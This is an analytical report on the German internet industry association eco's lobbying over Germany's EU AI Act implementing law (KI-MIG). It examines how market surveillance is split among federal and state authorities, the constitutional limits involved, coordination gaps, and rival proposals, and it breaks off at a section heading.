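# eco's positions on Germany's implementation of the EU AI Act

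## Who eco is and what Germany had to decide

eco, the German Association of the Internet Industry (Verband der Internetwirtschaft), is a trade association with its headquarters in Cologne and an office in Berlin. It dates from 1995. Its members make their money with or on the internet: network operators, internet service providers, hardware and software suppliers, providers of online content. From May 2024 eco lobbied the German parliament and government on the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, so German politicians could not rewrite the duties it places on companies. They had to decide who would check that companies fulfil those duties, how the various authorities would come to agree with one another, and how much work and expense the national rules would add. The result is the AI Market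 Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act, in force since 29 July 2026 and usually known by its German abbreviation, KI-MIG.

eco puts its membership at about 1,000 companies. The figure in the Lobbyregister's *eco* (2026) is somewhat lower, at 918 members on 18 June 2026. The Lobbyregister is the public register in which organisations must declare themselves if they lobby the Bundestag, the federal parliament, or the federal government; eco has been on it since 3 March 2022. For 2025 eco reported lobbying expenses of between €790,001 and €800,000 and the equivalent of 5.07 full-time lobbying staff. It named eleven people who lobby in person, among them the chair of its board, Oliver Süme. These resources had to stretch a long way, since eco's entry covers 46 legislative projects, including cybersecurity law and the protection of critical infrastructure. The AI Act is one of the 46.

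### What the AI Act leaves to member states

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its original text set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. It bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, and requires companies to disclose certain other uses. The European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, but the EU relies on national authorities to supervise most other AI systems.

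The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), traces the national tasks to three articles:

- **Article 70, authorities.** Each member state had to name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025. One of the market surveillance authorities also had to serve as the country's single point of contact.
- **Article 57, sandboxes.** Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies develop and test AI systems with an authority's guidance. The original deadline was 2 August 2026.
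- **Article 99, penalties.** The AI Act fixes the highest fines itself, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices. National law supplies the procedure and the penalties for lesser breaches.

A notifying authority has the fairly narrow job of approving and monitoring conformity assessment bodies, the testing organisations that examine certain products before they go on sale. Market surveillance is the larger task and the one eco fought over. The term comes from EU product safety law. Manufacturers normally need no state licence to sell a product. They declare that it meets the rules, in some cases after an outside test, and the authority checks afterwards. The federal government's bill (Bundesregierung, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026) describes how inspectors do this. They work with customs and online platforms, buy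 products anonymously, and test them with software or in laboratories. They may also inspect AI systems remotely through a programming interface. If a system breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to correct it or take it off the market.

Which authority checks a high-risk AI system depends heavily on why it counts as high-risk, and the AI Act has two routes to that status. Annex I lists 20 EU laws on products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans is a typical case. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control,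 and justice and democratic processes. A program that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III, whatever product it runs on. Exceptions exist for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk.

Most Annex I products, such as toys and medical devices, already have a supervisory authority. By default, the AI Act makes the same authority responsible for the AI inside them, though a member state may depart from this under certain conditions. The financial supervisor is the default authority for high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their regulated business. For law enforcement, border control, justice and elections, a member state must choose either its data protection authority or another body with equivalent guarantees of independence. For the rest of Annex III, including employment, education and critical infrastructure, no inspectorate of this type existed and the AI Act prescribes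 none, so Germany could choose freely only in these areas. eco wanted a single authority for everything, which meant asking the government to depart from several defaults.

### Why the Länder have a say

Germany's federal structure adds a complication. Under Article 83 of the constitution, the Basic Law, the 16 federal states (Länder) carry out federal laws in their own right unless the constitution provides or permits otherwise. The federation makes most of the laws, but the Länder employ most of the officials who apply them. By long practice, the same division holds for EU law that applies directly. An important exception allows the federation to set up national authorities for subjects on which it may legislate. One such authority is the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), which regulates telecoms, post, energy and rail.

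Product inspection follows the general rule. The Bundesnetzagentur inspects radio equipment, but Länder offices inspect toys and much other everyday machinery and equipment. The government's decision to build on existing inspectorates therefore involved the Länder, whether or not they were the right place for AI expertise. The government expected the new tasks to cost public authorities about €49 million a year, with €33.1 million falling on the Länder and their municipalities and €15.9 million on the federation. This partly explains why the Länder took a close interest in the bill.

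### From ministry draft to law

Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. Under the previous government, the economics and justice ministries (BMWK and BMJ) had written a draft, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, which did not become law. The new government gave the task to its digital ministry, the BMDS. The BMDS's own draft, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), is dated 11 September 2025. The consultation on it received 57 responses, according to the overview *EU AI Act Implementation*.

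The cabinet approved the bill on 11 February 2026. Some accounts put this a day earlier or later, but *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), a press release issued the same day by Bitkom, another digital industry association, confirms the date. On 13 February the government sent the bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber through which the Länder governments take part in federal legislation, and marked it as especially urgent. The Bundesrat normally has six weeks to comment before a bill goes to the Bundestag, but the government can forward an urgent bill after three. It forwarded this one on 9 March. The Bundestag held its first debate on 20 March, and its digital committee heard experts on 23 March. The Bundesrat adopted its opinion four days later, on 27 March, so the experts gave evidence without knowing the Länder's formal position. The Bundesregierung (2026) published that opinion with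 its own reply on 1 April.

The committee finished its work on 10 June. Its report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), records that the two governing groups, CDU/CSU and SPD, voted for an amended bill. The AfD and the Greens voted against it, and Die Linke abstained. The Greens objected, among other things, to the delay. In October 2025 they had urged the government to act, but they did not see a bill until March.

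The Bundestag passed the bill on 11 June, according to the Bundesrat's official decision, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), though some secondary accounts give other dates. The same document records that on 10 July the Bundesrat decided not to call the mediation committee, the joint body in which the two chambers negotiate over a disputed bill. Simmons & Simmons write that the Bundesrat gave its consent that day, but the act did not require consent. Through the Bundesrat, the Länder can veto some federal acts, but they could only delay the KI-MIG, because the Bundestag can outvote the Bundesrat's objection. The opening formula of the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the version published in the law gazette, accordingly names only the Bundestag.

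In the meantime, the EU had changed the law Germany was implementing. On 29 June 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the "digital omnibus" on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act (Rat der Europäischen Union, *Abstimmungsergebnis*, 2026). The Bundestag committee had already adjusted the German bill for one of these amendments, which moves machinery to a different part of Annex I.

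The act is dated 22 July and appeared in the law gazette on 28 July. It took effect the next day, when the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced its new role as market surveillance authority, single point of contact and complaints office. By then Germany was almost a year late in designating its authorities, and the AI Act's original general application date was four days away.

### Where eco stepped in

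eco declared AI Act implementation as a lobbying project on 12 June 2024. The Lobbyregister's *Umsetzung der EU KI-Verordnung (AI Act)* (2026) contains seven papers under that heading, 37 pages in all. eco sent every one of them to the Bundestag's parliamentary groups, committees and members, and most of them to ministries as well.

| Date of paper | Pages | Ministries addressed | State of the legislation |
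|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2024 | 5 | Justice; digital and transport; economics | AI Act not yet in force |
| 5 March 2025 | 7 | Digital and transport | Between the federal election and the new government |
| 28 March 2025 | 7 | None | Between the federal election and the new government |
| 4 June 2025 | 6 | BMDS | Two months before the Article 70 deadline |
| 2 September 2025 | 3 | BMDS | Nine days before the date on the ministry draft |
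| 2 October 2025 | 6 | BMDS | Ministry draft published |
| 14 October 2025 | 3 | BMDS | Ministry draft published |

eco filed the papers without individual titles. That of 2 September contains its core demands for the German act, and that of 2 October is its statement on the ministry draft. The timing says something about how eco worked. Five of the seven papers predate the draft, and all seven predate the cabinet decision, so eco put its written effort into the period when ministry officials were still choosing a structure. After the cabinet had decided, eco turned to press statements, in February and June 2026.

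On 12 March 2025 eco and the KI Bundesverband, the German association of AI companies, issued joint recommendations on AI policy for the incoming government. On 31 July 2025, two days before the deadline for naming authorities, eco complained publicly that Germany had still not named any. In eco's *After One Year of the AI Act* (2025), Süme said that the AI Act was mainly creating legal uncertainty and called for an open discussion about suspending individual requirements. eco asked for clear national rules in line with the European ones, fixed contact points for companies, and the planned sandboxes.

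As evidence, eco cited its own survey of IT decision-makers, 41% of whom named the unclear legal situation as the biggest hurdle to using AI. Security concerns followed closely at 40%, and lack of expertise at 30%. Since these shares add up to more than 100%, respondents must have been able to give several answers. The "unclear legal situation" could just as well refer to data protection law, or to the technical standards that the AI Act presupposes and that companies were still waiting for. The survey makes it plausible that firms were unsure of the law, but it is weak evidence that the missing German authority was the cause.

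eco did not speak at the hearing of 23 March 2026. The committee's ten experts included two representatives of industry associations, Marvin Pawelczyk of Bitkom and Robert Kilian of the KI Bundesverband, eco's partner in the joint position a year earlier. The others came from research institutions, from the consumer association vzbv, from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and from three federal authorities, among them the Bundesnetzagentur's president, Klaus Müller. It would be wrong to read this as a sign that eco lacked access to parliament. Only two months before, on 28 January, Süme had been on the list for a hearing on another digital law, the data governance bill, at the suggestion of the SPD; his name is in the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026).

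It is hard to establish how far any of this influenced the text. German bills now include a short passage on lobbying, the "executive footprint". In this bill, the Bundesregierung states there that it evaluated the submissions it received and that none of them substantially determined the content. That is the government's own account, and it covers the cabinet's bill, not the amendments that the governing groups added in June. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about crediting eco's influence where the KI-MIG matches its requests, especially as other associations often asked for the same thing.

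By spring 2026 eco had turned part of its attention to Brussels. In April it published a joint industry statement on the digital omnibus. In May it published a letter in which leading digital associations urged the federal government to press for longer transition periods and less bureaucracy. On 31 July, two days after the KI-MIG took effect, eco published an information paper for companies on the AI Act's transparency duties, which apply to firms of every size and sector.

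## Whether one authority should supervise all AI

eco arrived at its demand for a single authority in stages. In May 2024, in eco's *Position Paper on the implementation of the EU AI Regulation (AI Act)* (2024), the association did not yet name a candidate. It asked the government to choose soon, to consider how the chosen authority would fit in with existing regulators, and to make sure that it could apply the AI Act uniformly throughout Germany. eco regarded uniform application as a precondition for a central point of contact.

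By September 2025 eco (2025) had settled on the Bundesnetzagentur, for which it wanted "a central role". It still expected other authorities to be involved, since in the same paper it asked for ways to settle conflicts between authorities or to have them recognise each other's decisions.

eco's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (October 2025), a response to the ministry draft, gives the fullest account of its position. The draft left AI in regulated products to the existing inspectorates. eco called this understandable because some industries have long-established supervisors with specialist knowledge, but in the long run it preferred a one-stop shop, with the Bundesnetzagentur as the only authority. It argued that this would reduce companies' administrative work and make supervision more coherent. eco was most worried about diverging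 interpretations where firms develop and use AI systems across several sectors. It proposed no new wording for the draft, but asked that future evaluations look for areas where Germany could centralise further.

In February 2026, eco (2026) left out the remark about the long run and called for "the broadest possible centralisation of market supervision". This sounds firmer but is vaguer, because eco did not repeat that the Bundesnetzagentur should be the only authority, and "possible" allows almost any exception.

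### How the KI-MIG divides the work

eco got the Bundesnetzagentur as the default authority, with a long list of exceptions. Section 2 of the act, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, divides supervision as follows:

| Paragraph | AI systems | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything the act does not assign elsewhere, including most private uses in Annex III | Bundesnetzagentur |
| 2 | AI connected with products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and medical devices | The authority that already inspects the product |
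| 3 and 4 | AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity | BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, or another financial supervisor |
| 5 | High-risk AI for law enforcement, border control, justice and elections, except in Länder bodies | An independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |
| 6 | AI that public bodies of the Länder supply or use | Authorities chosen under Länder law |
| 7 | AI that federal tax authorities use in taxation | Bundesnetzagentur, which needs the finance ministry's agreement to enforce the rules |
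| 8 | AI that media providers use for journalism or advertising | Authorities chosen under Länder law, with separate rules for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle |

Under the exception in paragraph 2, a product inspectorate enforces the AI Act's bans and transparency duties, as well as the high-risk requirements, for the products it supervises. The Bundesrat wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to enforce the bans everywhere, arguing that the Länder would otherwise have to build up extra expertise. The Bundesregierung refused because it thought a company should deal with only one authority for all its AI Act duties in a given sector.

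BaFin supervises AI systems at 25 categories of firm, from banks and insurers to crypto service providers, but only where the system has a "direct" connection with the regulated activity. This includes software that assesses a borrower's credit, but software that selects a bank's employees falls to the Bundesnetzagentur. The Bundesrat wanted to delete the word "direct" and warned that banks and supervisors would constantly have to ask whether a system's connection was direct. The government expected most cases to be clear and argued that, without the word, BaFin would need expertise far outside financial supervision.

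The rule for tax authorities is the oddest on the list. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects a federal tax authority of breaking the AI Act, it can set the finance ministry a deadline to agree to enforcement measures. If they don't agree in time, the case passes to the ministry, which then supervises an authority in its own field.

The chamber in paragraph 5 exists because the AI Act requires a fully independent supervisor for these sensitive uses. Under section 4, its three members are the Bundesnetzagentur's president, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority and may neither seek nor accept instructions. Staff who work for the chamber answer only to them, and the chamber reports to the Bundestag every year. It cannot decide whether the police met the legal conditions for using a system in an individual case. According to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines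 Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the chamber is modelled on the ruling chambers in which the Bundesnetzagentur already decides regulatory cases. Its weak point is that the same three people run an agency partly supervised by the digital ministry, so they must be independent as chamber members but not as heads of the agency. In its October statement, eco commented on sections 3 and 5 of the draft but not on section 4.

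Paragraph 6 considerably narrows the chamber's remit. The chamber supervises AI used by the federal police, but not AI used by a Land's police force. The Bundesrat pointed out that the Länder and municipalities account for the large majority of public-sector AI use.

Section 3 takes a similar approach to notifying authorities. Those that already approve testing organisations for a product also do so for the AI in it. For biometric systems, the Federal Office for Information Security does this until Germany names the authority required by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which then takes over. eco asked only for a forum where the notifying authorities could exchange experience and work out criteria for withdrawing accreditation.

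### One supplier, four authorities

Suppose a software company has four products, each with a different kind of customer:

- It sells hiring software to a retail chain. The Bundesnetzagentur is responsible, because employment is an Annex III area and no exception applies.
- It sells credit-scoring software to a bank. BaFin is responsible, because paragraph 3 covers systems that a bank uses, including those it has bought.
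- It sells diagnostic software that is itself a medical device. The existing medical device authority is responsible, normally a Länder office.
- It sells software that grades pupils to a state school. The Land's own designated authority is responsible.

Which authority is responsible depends on who buys the software. If the bank also buys the hiring software, the Bundesnetzagentur remains responsible for it, but if a Land ministry buys it, the Land's authority takes over. If an online shop buys the scoring software to decide which customers may pay later, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises it instead of BaFin. In *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU)2024/1689* (2026), the Federation of German Industries (BDI) asked that BaFin supervise all credit scoring, inside and outside the financial sector.

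The school is the least clear case. Authorities in all 16 Länder could end up examining a grading program sold throughout Germany. It is also unclear who supervises the supplier, because Paragraph 6 applies where a public body of a Land supplies or uses AI, but here the supplier is a private company. One possible reading is that the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the supplier's own duties while the Land's authority supervises the school.

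For this supplier, eco is right about administrative work. Four authorities must get to know the same company, and each may ask for its technical documentation. With eco's one-stop shop, the supplier would deal with two authorities, the Bundesnetzagentur for all the AI and the medical device authority, which would still inspect the device itself. But the result depends on the company. The following count includes the ordinary supervisor of a medical device or a bank and leaves out data protection authorities.

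| Company | Authorities under the KI-MIG | Authorities under eco's one-stop shop |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of all four products | 4 | 2 |
| Supplier of hiring software to private firms | 1 | 1 |
| Manufacturer of medical devices with AI | 1 | 2 |
| Bank using AI for credit scoring and hiring | 2 | 2 |

eco's model favours firms that sell software across sectors, while manufacturers that stay within one sector would have to deal with an additional authority. eco's members include hardware and software suppliers, which may partly explain its position. eco did not quantify the savings. The government's estimate of zero cost to business does not show them either, because it counts only duties that the German act itself creates.

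The example partly supports eco's claim about conflicting interpretations. All four products raise some of the same questions, such as whether a program counts as an AI system or how much human oversight is enough. Four authorities could give different answers, and a supplier that builds all its products on the same software would have to satisfy the strictest. Other questions are specific to each product. Experience with job applications is little help in deciding how many missed tumours are acceptable, so a single authority would need specialists in both. eco's claim was also a forecast. In its October statement, eco named no case in which German authorities had contradicted each other over the AI Act, and it could hardly have done so because no authorities were yet in place.

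The Bundesrat gave the example of tax software, which the Länder develop jointly. One Land writes a program and the others adopt it. Under paragraph 6, up to 16 authorities could assess the same program and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority responsible for the Land that wrote the program should decide for all of them. Tax law already has a similar rule for data protection. The government promised to examine the idea, but the final act does not include it.

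### The constitutional objection

The ministry draft of September 2025 had no paragraph on Länder bodies, and under it the Bundesnetzagentur would also have supervised Länder police forces and schools. The conference of Germany's independent data protection authorities (DSK) considered this a clear breach of the Basic Law.

DSK's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) argues that the Basic Law limits which uses of AI the Bundesnetzagentur may supervise. Article 87(3) of the Basic Law permits national authorities of this kind as an exception, and the federation may give them tasks only in matters on which it may legislate. The ministry had relied mainly on the federation's power to make economic law. The DSK accepted that this power covers a Länder body that develops AI for a market. It argued that the power does not cover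 a police force that uses facial recognition, or a school authority that develops grading software for its own use, because no market is involved and police and school law belong to the Länder alone. To judge such uses, the Bundesnetzagentur would have to examine in detail legal questions that the Basic Law reserves to Länder authorities.

Hamburg objected on the same ground. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute, also thought the draft might be unconstitutional and noted that it did not distinguish between private and public users of AI.

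The argument is strong, but it only protects the Länder's own bodies from federal inspection and does not give private companies a right to be inspected by a Land. The constitution was therefore not a major obstacle to eco's one-stop shop covering private companies, and the KI-MIG makes a federal authority responsible for most of their Annex III systems. It was a serious obstacle to covering state schools and Länder police forces, and eco did not address that obstacle in its October statement.

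The government gave way to the DSK's objection and added paragraph 6 to the cabinet's bill. It later cited "considerable constitutional doubts" about letting a federal authority supervise Länder bodies. The change moved the law further from what the industry associations wanted. KI Bundesverband's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) lists the fragmented responsibilities in the Länder as its first point of criticism. BDI also feared that the Länder would interpret the AI Act in different ways.

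The DSK also wanted the data protection authorities to take the place of the independent chamber, but it did not prevail. The AI Act also permits another body with equivalent independence, but the DSK took this to mean only bodies that already enforce data protection in police work. It added that the data protection authorities would remain responsible for the same systems anyway, so the Bundesnetzagentur would just be an additional supervisor. The duplication it described is real, although the DSK was arguing for its own members' powers.

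The government preferred the chamber because, in its view, data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation. It also feared unclear boundaries between authorities, differing interpretations and competition for scarce AI specialists. BDI agreed and added that data protection authorities had tended to be sceptical of innovation. The Bundesrat doubted that the chamber met the AI Act's conditions and warned of infringement proceedings against Germany. The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and found no breach of EU law.

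### Who should inspect AI in products

In the dispute over paragraph 2, by contrast, the government had to decide which arrangement would work better. The AI Act allows a member state to depart from the default for products, and the government did not claim that the Basic Law prevented this.

BDI, whose members include many manufacturers, wanted the product inspectorates to stay in charge so that decisions would still draw on knowledge of each field. But it supported the Bundesnetzagentur as the central authority and hoped for a more integrated structure later, provided that existing sector responsibilities remained in place. It also wanted borderline cases settled early. A radar sensor in a car, for example, can fall under both parts of Annex I, and BDI thought the Federal Motor Transport Authority should then be responsible.

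The Bundesrat took the opposite view and asked the Bundestag to delete paragraph 2 and give the product cases to the Bundesnetzagentur. It argued that the bill encouraged the federation and the Länder to build duplicate structures. It considered the principle of "one authority, one product" misguided here and wanted the federation to use its right to depart from the default to keep the Länder's expenses down. The Länder were eco's most powerful allies on this point, though eco's reasons did not include saving the Länder money. The Länder had not all started from the same position, as Hessen had fully endorsed the ministry's reasoning on the alternatives to its model in the consultation on the ministry draft.

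That reasoning was mostly about time. The government had considered a single authority for all AI systems, if necessary through a treaty between the federation and the Länder, and concluded that it could not complete the process before the deadline. The cabinet approved the bill six months after that deadline. A treaty among 17 governments would still have caused further delay, but lack of time is a weak argument against ever having a single authority.

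In its reply to the Bundesrat, the government defended its model on the merits, calling it a "hybrid" of central and sectoral supervision. It said the risk of an AI system cannot be judged separately from the machine, toy or medical device that contains it, so one authority should assess both together. Companies would keep dealing with the authorities they already knew, which would become their "one-stop shop" for AI as well. Many of the industries concerned had asked for this.

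The government used eco's term for a different arrangement. eco meant that one authority would enforce the AI Act for all products, while the government meant that each product would have one authority enforcing all the laws that apply to it. Both arrangements spare some companies from dealing with a second authority. Which spares more depends on how many companies resemble the supplier with four products and how many resemble the device manufacturer, and neither eco nor the government gave numbers.

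Hamburg had disagreed with the government and wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to take over most product cases, though not medical devices. It pointed out that most products already fall under several inspectorates, because separate rules on safety, radio equipment and waste apply to the same item. It also argued that if scarce specialists and the risk of diverging interpretations justified centralising the supervision of police AI, the same reasoning applied to products. The second point is hard to answer. The government's best defence is that it could build on existing product inspectorates for toys and machines but had none for policing.

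The Bundesrat asked for a clause that would let the federation and individual Länder transfer supervision of AI in Länder bodies to the Bundesnetzagentur by treaty. It cited an agreement of 4 December 2025 in which the federal chancellor and the heads of the Länder governments named the AI Act as a suitable subject for pooling administrative work. It also suggested amending the Basic Law. The government said it would examine the treaty option. In the final act, paragraph 2 is unchanged from the bill, and paragraph 6 has no treaty clause.

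In a resolution adopted together with the act, the Bundestag declared that Germany should continue to pursue the goal of a one-stop shop within its federal order. eco can cite this declaration, but it is not binding. It appears among the Bundestag's general observations, and the resolution's only request to the government concerns the quality of the Bundesnetzagentur's advice. The resolution neither defines a one-stop shop nor sets a date for one, so eco and the government could each claim that it supports their own version. The next scheduled opportunity to reopen the question is the evaluation of the supervisory structure, which the government has promised within three years.

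## How federal and state authorities are to reach the same answers

eco's main criticism of the KI-MIG in 2026 was that nobody can make the many authorities agree. The act sets up a Coordination and Competence Centre (KoKIVO) at the Bundesnetzagentur, which is supposed to promote uniform decisions. In February eco objected that the centre "has no directive powers" and warned that, without binding cooperation mechanisms, authorities would interpret and enforce the AI Act differently. The Bundestag then amended the bill, but in June eco (2026) repeated the objection and warned of a "federal patchwork".

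In its reply to the Bundesrat, the federal government accepted that legal uncertainty could arise if authorities assessed AI systems differently. The disagreement was over how far the law could go to prevent differing assessments.

### What the centre and the authorities must do

Section 5 of the act, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, gives the centre five tasks:

1. It supports market surveillance authorities, notifying authorities and the national accreditation body in complex decisions, if they ask for help.
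2. It coordinates cooperation between the authorities and works towards uniform answers to "horizontal" legal questions. These arise whatever the product is.
3. It helps to draw up voluntary codes of conduct.
4. It ensures that civil society, trade unions, business, researchers and the Länder are involved regularly and transparently.
5. It offers training, general information and recommendations for testing AI systems.

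The centre may call in outside experts for the first three tasks and set up committees of officials to help with coordination. But nothing on the list allows it to decide a case or overrule an authority's decision. In October 2025 eco had asked that the centre actively work towards coherent decisions as well as give advice. The second task is almost exactly that, so eco's remaining complaint is about the means of achieving it.

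Section 9 requires the authorities to cooperate "in a spirit of trust" and pass on findings that could matter for another authority's work. If an inspection or measure involves the responsibilities of several authorities, they must tell each other what they intend to do. They must also involve the data protection authorities, the cartel office and the future cybersecurity authority for digital products when a matter affects those bodies' fields. Before acting against a public body, they must normally give the ministry or authority that oversees it a chance to comment.

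The authorities may exchange trade secrets and personal data where strictly necessary, and use them in their own proceedings. This could save a supplier from submitting the same documents several times, though no authority has to limit itself to what another has collected. The Bundesnetzagentur also receives a copy of every AI Act complaint that another market surveillance authority handles, so it should be well placed to notice when the authorities' practices diverge.

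eco's October statement was positive about section 9 overall, but eco feared that cooperation would exist only on paper. All these duties concern information and consultation, and an authority can fulfil every one of them without changing its mind.

### What happens when two authorities disagree

Suppose schools in two Länder use the same program to grade pupils' work. One Land's authority is satisfied that teachers can check and correct the grades, but the other Land's authority considers this human oversight too weak. The two authorities share their findings, and either can ask the centre for an expert opinion. The centre can bring the case before a committee of federal and Länder authorities and publish a general recommendation on how to test such programs. If the authorities still disagree, the KI-MIG provides no further step, so one may order its schools to stop using the program while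 schools in the other Land continue using it.

Anyone affected by an order can generally challenge it in the administrative courts. But a court rules only on the order in front of it, so the authorities might have to wait for a higher court to give them a common answer.

Simmons & Simmons also conclude that the act has no binding way to resolve conflicting interpretations or disputes over who is responsible. They contrast it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, whose "consistency mechanism" lets the European Data Protection Board resolve disagreements between supervisory authorities. The GDPR shows that authorities can be independent and still have another body settle their disputes. It is less useful as a model for Germany, because the board's powers come from EU law and mainly cover disputes between authorities in different member states. The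 Bundestag could not simply give a German agency the same powers over the Länder.

The KI-MIG goes further than consultation in two places. Under the rule for federal tax authorities, the finance ministry settles the case if no agreement is reached. Section 10 requires the Bundesnetzagentur and the Federal Office for Information Security, which is standing in for the future cybersecurity authority, to draw up joint specifications for testing the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. BaFin writes its own for the financial sector, but needs the agreement of both. The act does not state whether a Land authority has to follow these specifications.

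### How far a federal body may bind the Länder

In its reply to the Bundesrat, the Bundesregierung argued that the Bundesnetzagentur cannot make binding decisions for a Land authority because the constitution prohibits "mixed administration". Under this rule, the federation and the Länder must each carry out their own tasks on their own responsibility, unless the Basic Law provides otherwise. The centre therefore has no powers of decision and can only advise and support Länder authorities. Hamburg had already argued that the wish for uniform application could not override the constitution.

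eco did not address this obstacle in its October statement or in its press statements of February and June 2026. It is a serious gap, because a power to instruct Länder authorities is the most obvious remedy for the defect eco complained about. However, the government's argument covers only Länder authorities. It does not explain why the centre could not bind another federal authority such as BaFin, and eco could have asked for at least that much.

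Article 84(2) of the Basic Law may offer another route, which neither eco nor the government's reply discussed. It allows the federal government, with the Bundesrat's consent, to issue general administrative rules for Länder authorities that carry out federal laws. Lawyers would have to settle whether this extends to an EU regulation. Such rules could standardise how authorities approach individual cases, but could not decide them.

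The Bundesrat wanted the centre to develop a principle of "one tests for all", under which federal and Länder authorities would recognise each other's tests and assessments. It also asked for a study of what would happen if the principle became mandatory. The government refused to commission the study, pointing to the general evaluation of the act and adding that the centre could not evaluate a structure to which it belonged. The government had not conclusively examined whether one Land could carry out binding tests for another, which it said depended mainly on the Länder's own law.

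### eco's remedies

In October eco suggested six ways to make the authorities' decisions more consistent. It described most of them in only a few words, so the middle column below gives the most likely interpretation.

| Proposal | How it would work | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition of decisions | One authority assesses a system and the others accept the result | All authorities covered, if a law or treaty required it |
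| Administrative agreements | Authorities set down in writing who checks what and when they consult each other | The authorities that sign |
| Regular exchanges and joint working structures | Officials compare cases and interpretations | Nobody |
| Forum for notifying authorities | Authorities share experience and work out when a testing organisation should lose its accreditation | Nobody, unless the authorities adopt the criteria |
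| Guidelines made at EU level | Authorities in all member states work from the same text | Nobody directly |
| Formal advisory board | Business and civil society report problems and propose solutions | Nobody |

Mutual recognition would help most in the grading case, and it is close to what the Bundesrat wanted. But if the first authority makes a mistake, the others would adopt it, and a supplier could launch its product in the Land with the most lenient inspectors. It would not help where authorities examine different products that raise the same legal question, as with hiring software and credit scoring.

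Administrative agreements are the easiest of the binding options to introduce. The KI-MIG already uses them elsewhere, for example to settle which financial supervisor is responsible for firms outside BaFin's remit. Section 9 does not prevent authorities from concluding more, but no Land would have to sign.

eco wanted the guidelines planned in the ministry draft to come from the European level if possible. At the very least, it expected the centre to stay in close contact with the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the AI Act. Authorities in Germany and France may disagree as easily as those in two Länder, and EU guidelines would address this problem, which no German committee can solve. The drawback is that German authorities have to start work before all the European guidance is ready.

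eco used the word "binding" loosely. Its October examples of "binding and clearly designed" cooperation included regular exchanges, which oblige authorities to meet at most. This makes its later criticism harder to pin down, since eco did not spell out who should be able to instruct whom.

### What other organisations proposed

BVDW, an association of more than 600 digital businesses, made the most far-reaching proposal. Its *Position zur nationalen Durchführung der KI-Verordnung (KI-VO)* (2026), published in April, called for the centre to become a decision-making body. The centre would decide cross-sector questions, such as how to classify a system or which test criteria to use, through a formal procedure and publish the results. All authorities could take part, and the decisions would bind even those that did not. BVDW wanted safeguards for sectors such as the media, where supervision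 must remain independent of the state.

BVDW's position is much clearer than eco's. It argued that federal and sectoral responsibilities would remain intact because every authority could help shape the decisions. But a Land authority that was outvoted or stayed away would still have to follow a decision made in a federal body. On the government's reading of the constitution, a right to take part would hardly solve that problem.

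BDI asked for less. It wanted the centre to mediate early in disputes and to provide "de facto binding" orientation through guidelines, coordinated opinions and transparent procedures. An authority could still depart from the guidance, but it would have to defend its decision against a published common position. This would fit the constitutional limits better than BVDW's model and could work well as long as most authorities respected the centre's expertise, but it would fail if an authority was determined to decide differently. BDI also wanted the centre to ensure that German companies did not face stricter inspections than competitors elsewhere in the EU.

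The campaign group AlgorithmWatch agreed with eco on the advisory board. In *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, written for the Bundestag hearing, Sombetzki (2026) proposed an AI advisory council modelled on the one that advises Germany's coordinator for the EU's Digital Services Act. The council would recommend how to apply the AI Act effectively and uniformly. Its members could question the authorities and inspect documents, including the final reports from regulatory sandboxes. It would adopt its own rules of procedure, commission studies, normally meet in public and have a funded office to support it.

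eco wanted a board mainly so that officials would hear early about practical problems and possible solutions. AlgorithmWatch wanted one that could also scrutinise the authorities, with civil society, researchers and the people affected by AI at its centre. BDI, for its part, asked for a council of industry experts. AlgorithmWatch criticised the centre's general duty to involve outsiders as vague, and eco wanted it formalised. All three organisations wanted a standing body of outsiders, but they would probably have disagreed over who got the seats.

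The Greens took up the idea of an independent council in a motion in the digital committee. They also wanted data protection authorities to issue guidelines that would bind market surveillance authorities on data protection questions. CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted the motion down on 10 June, according to the Bundestag committee's report.

### What the Bundestag added in June

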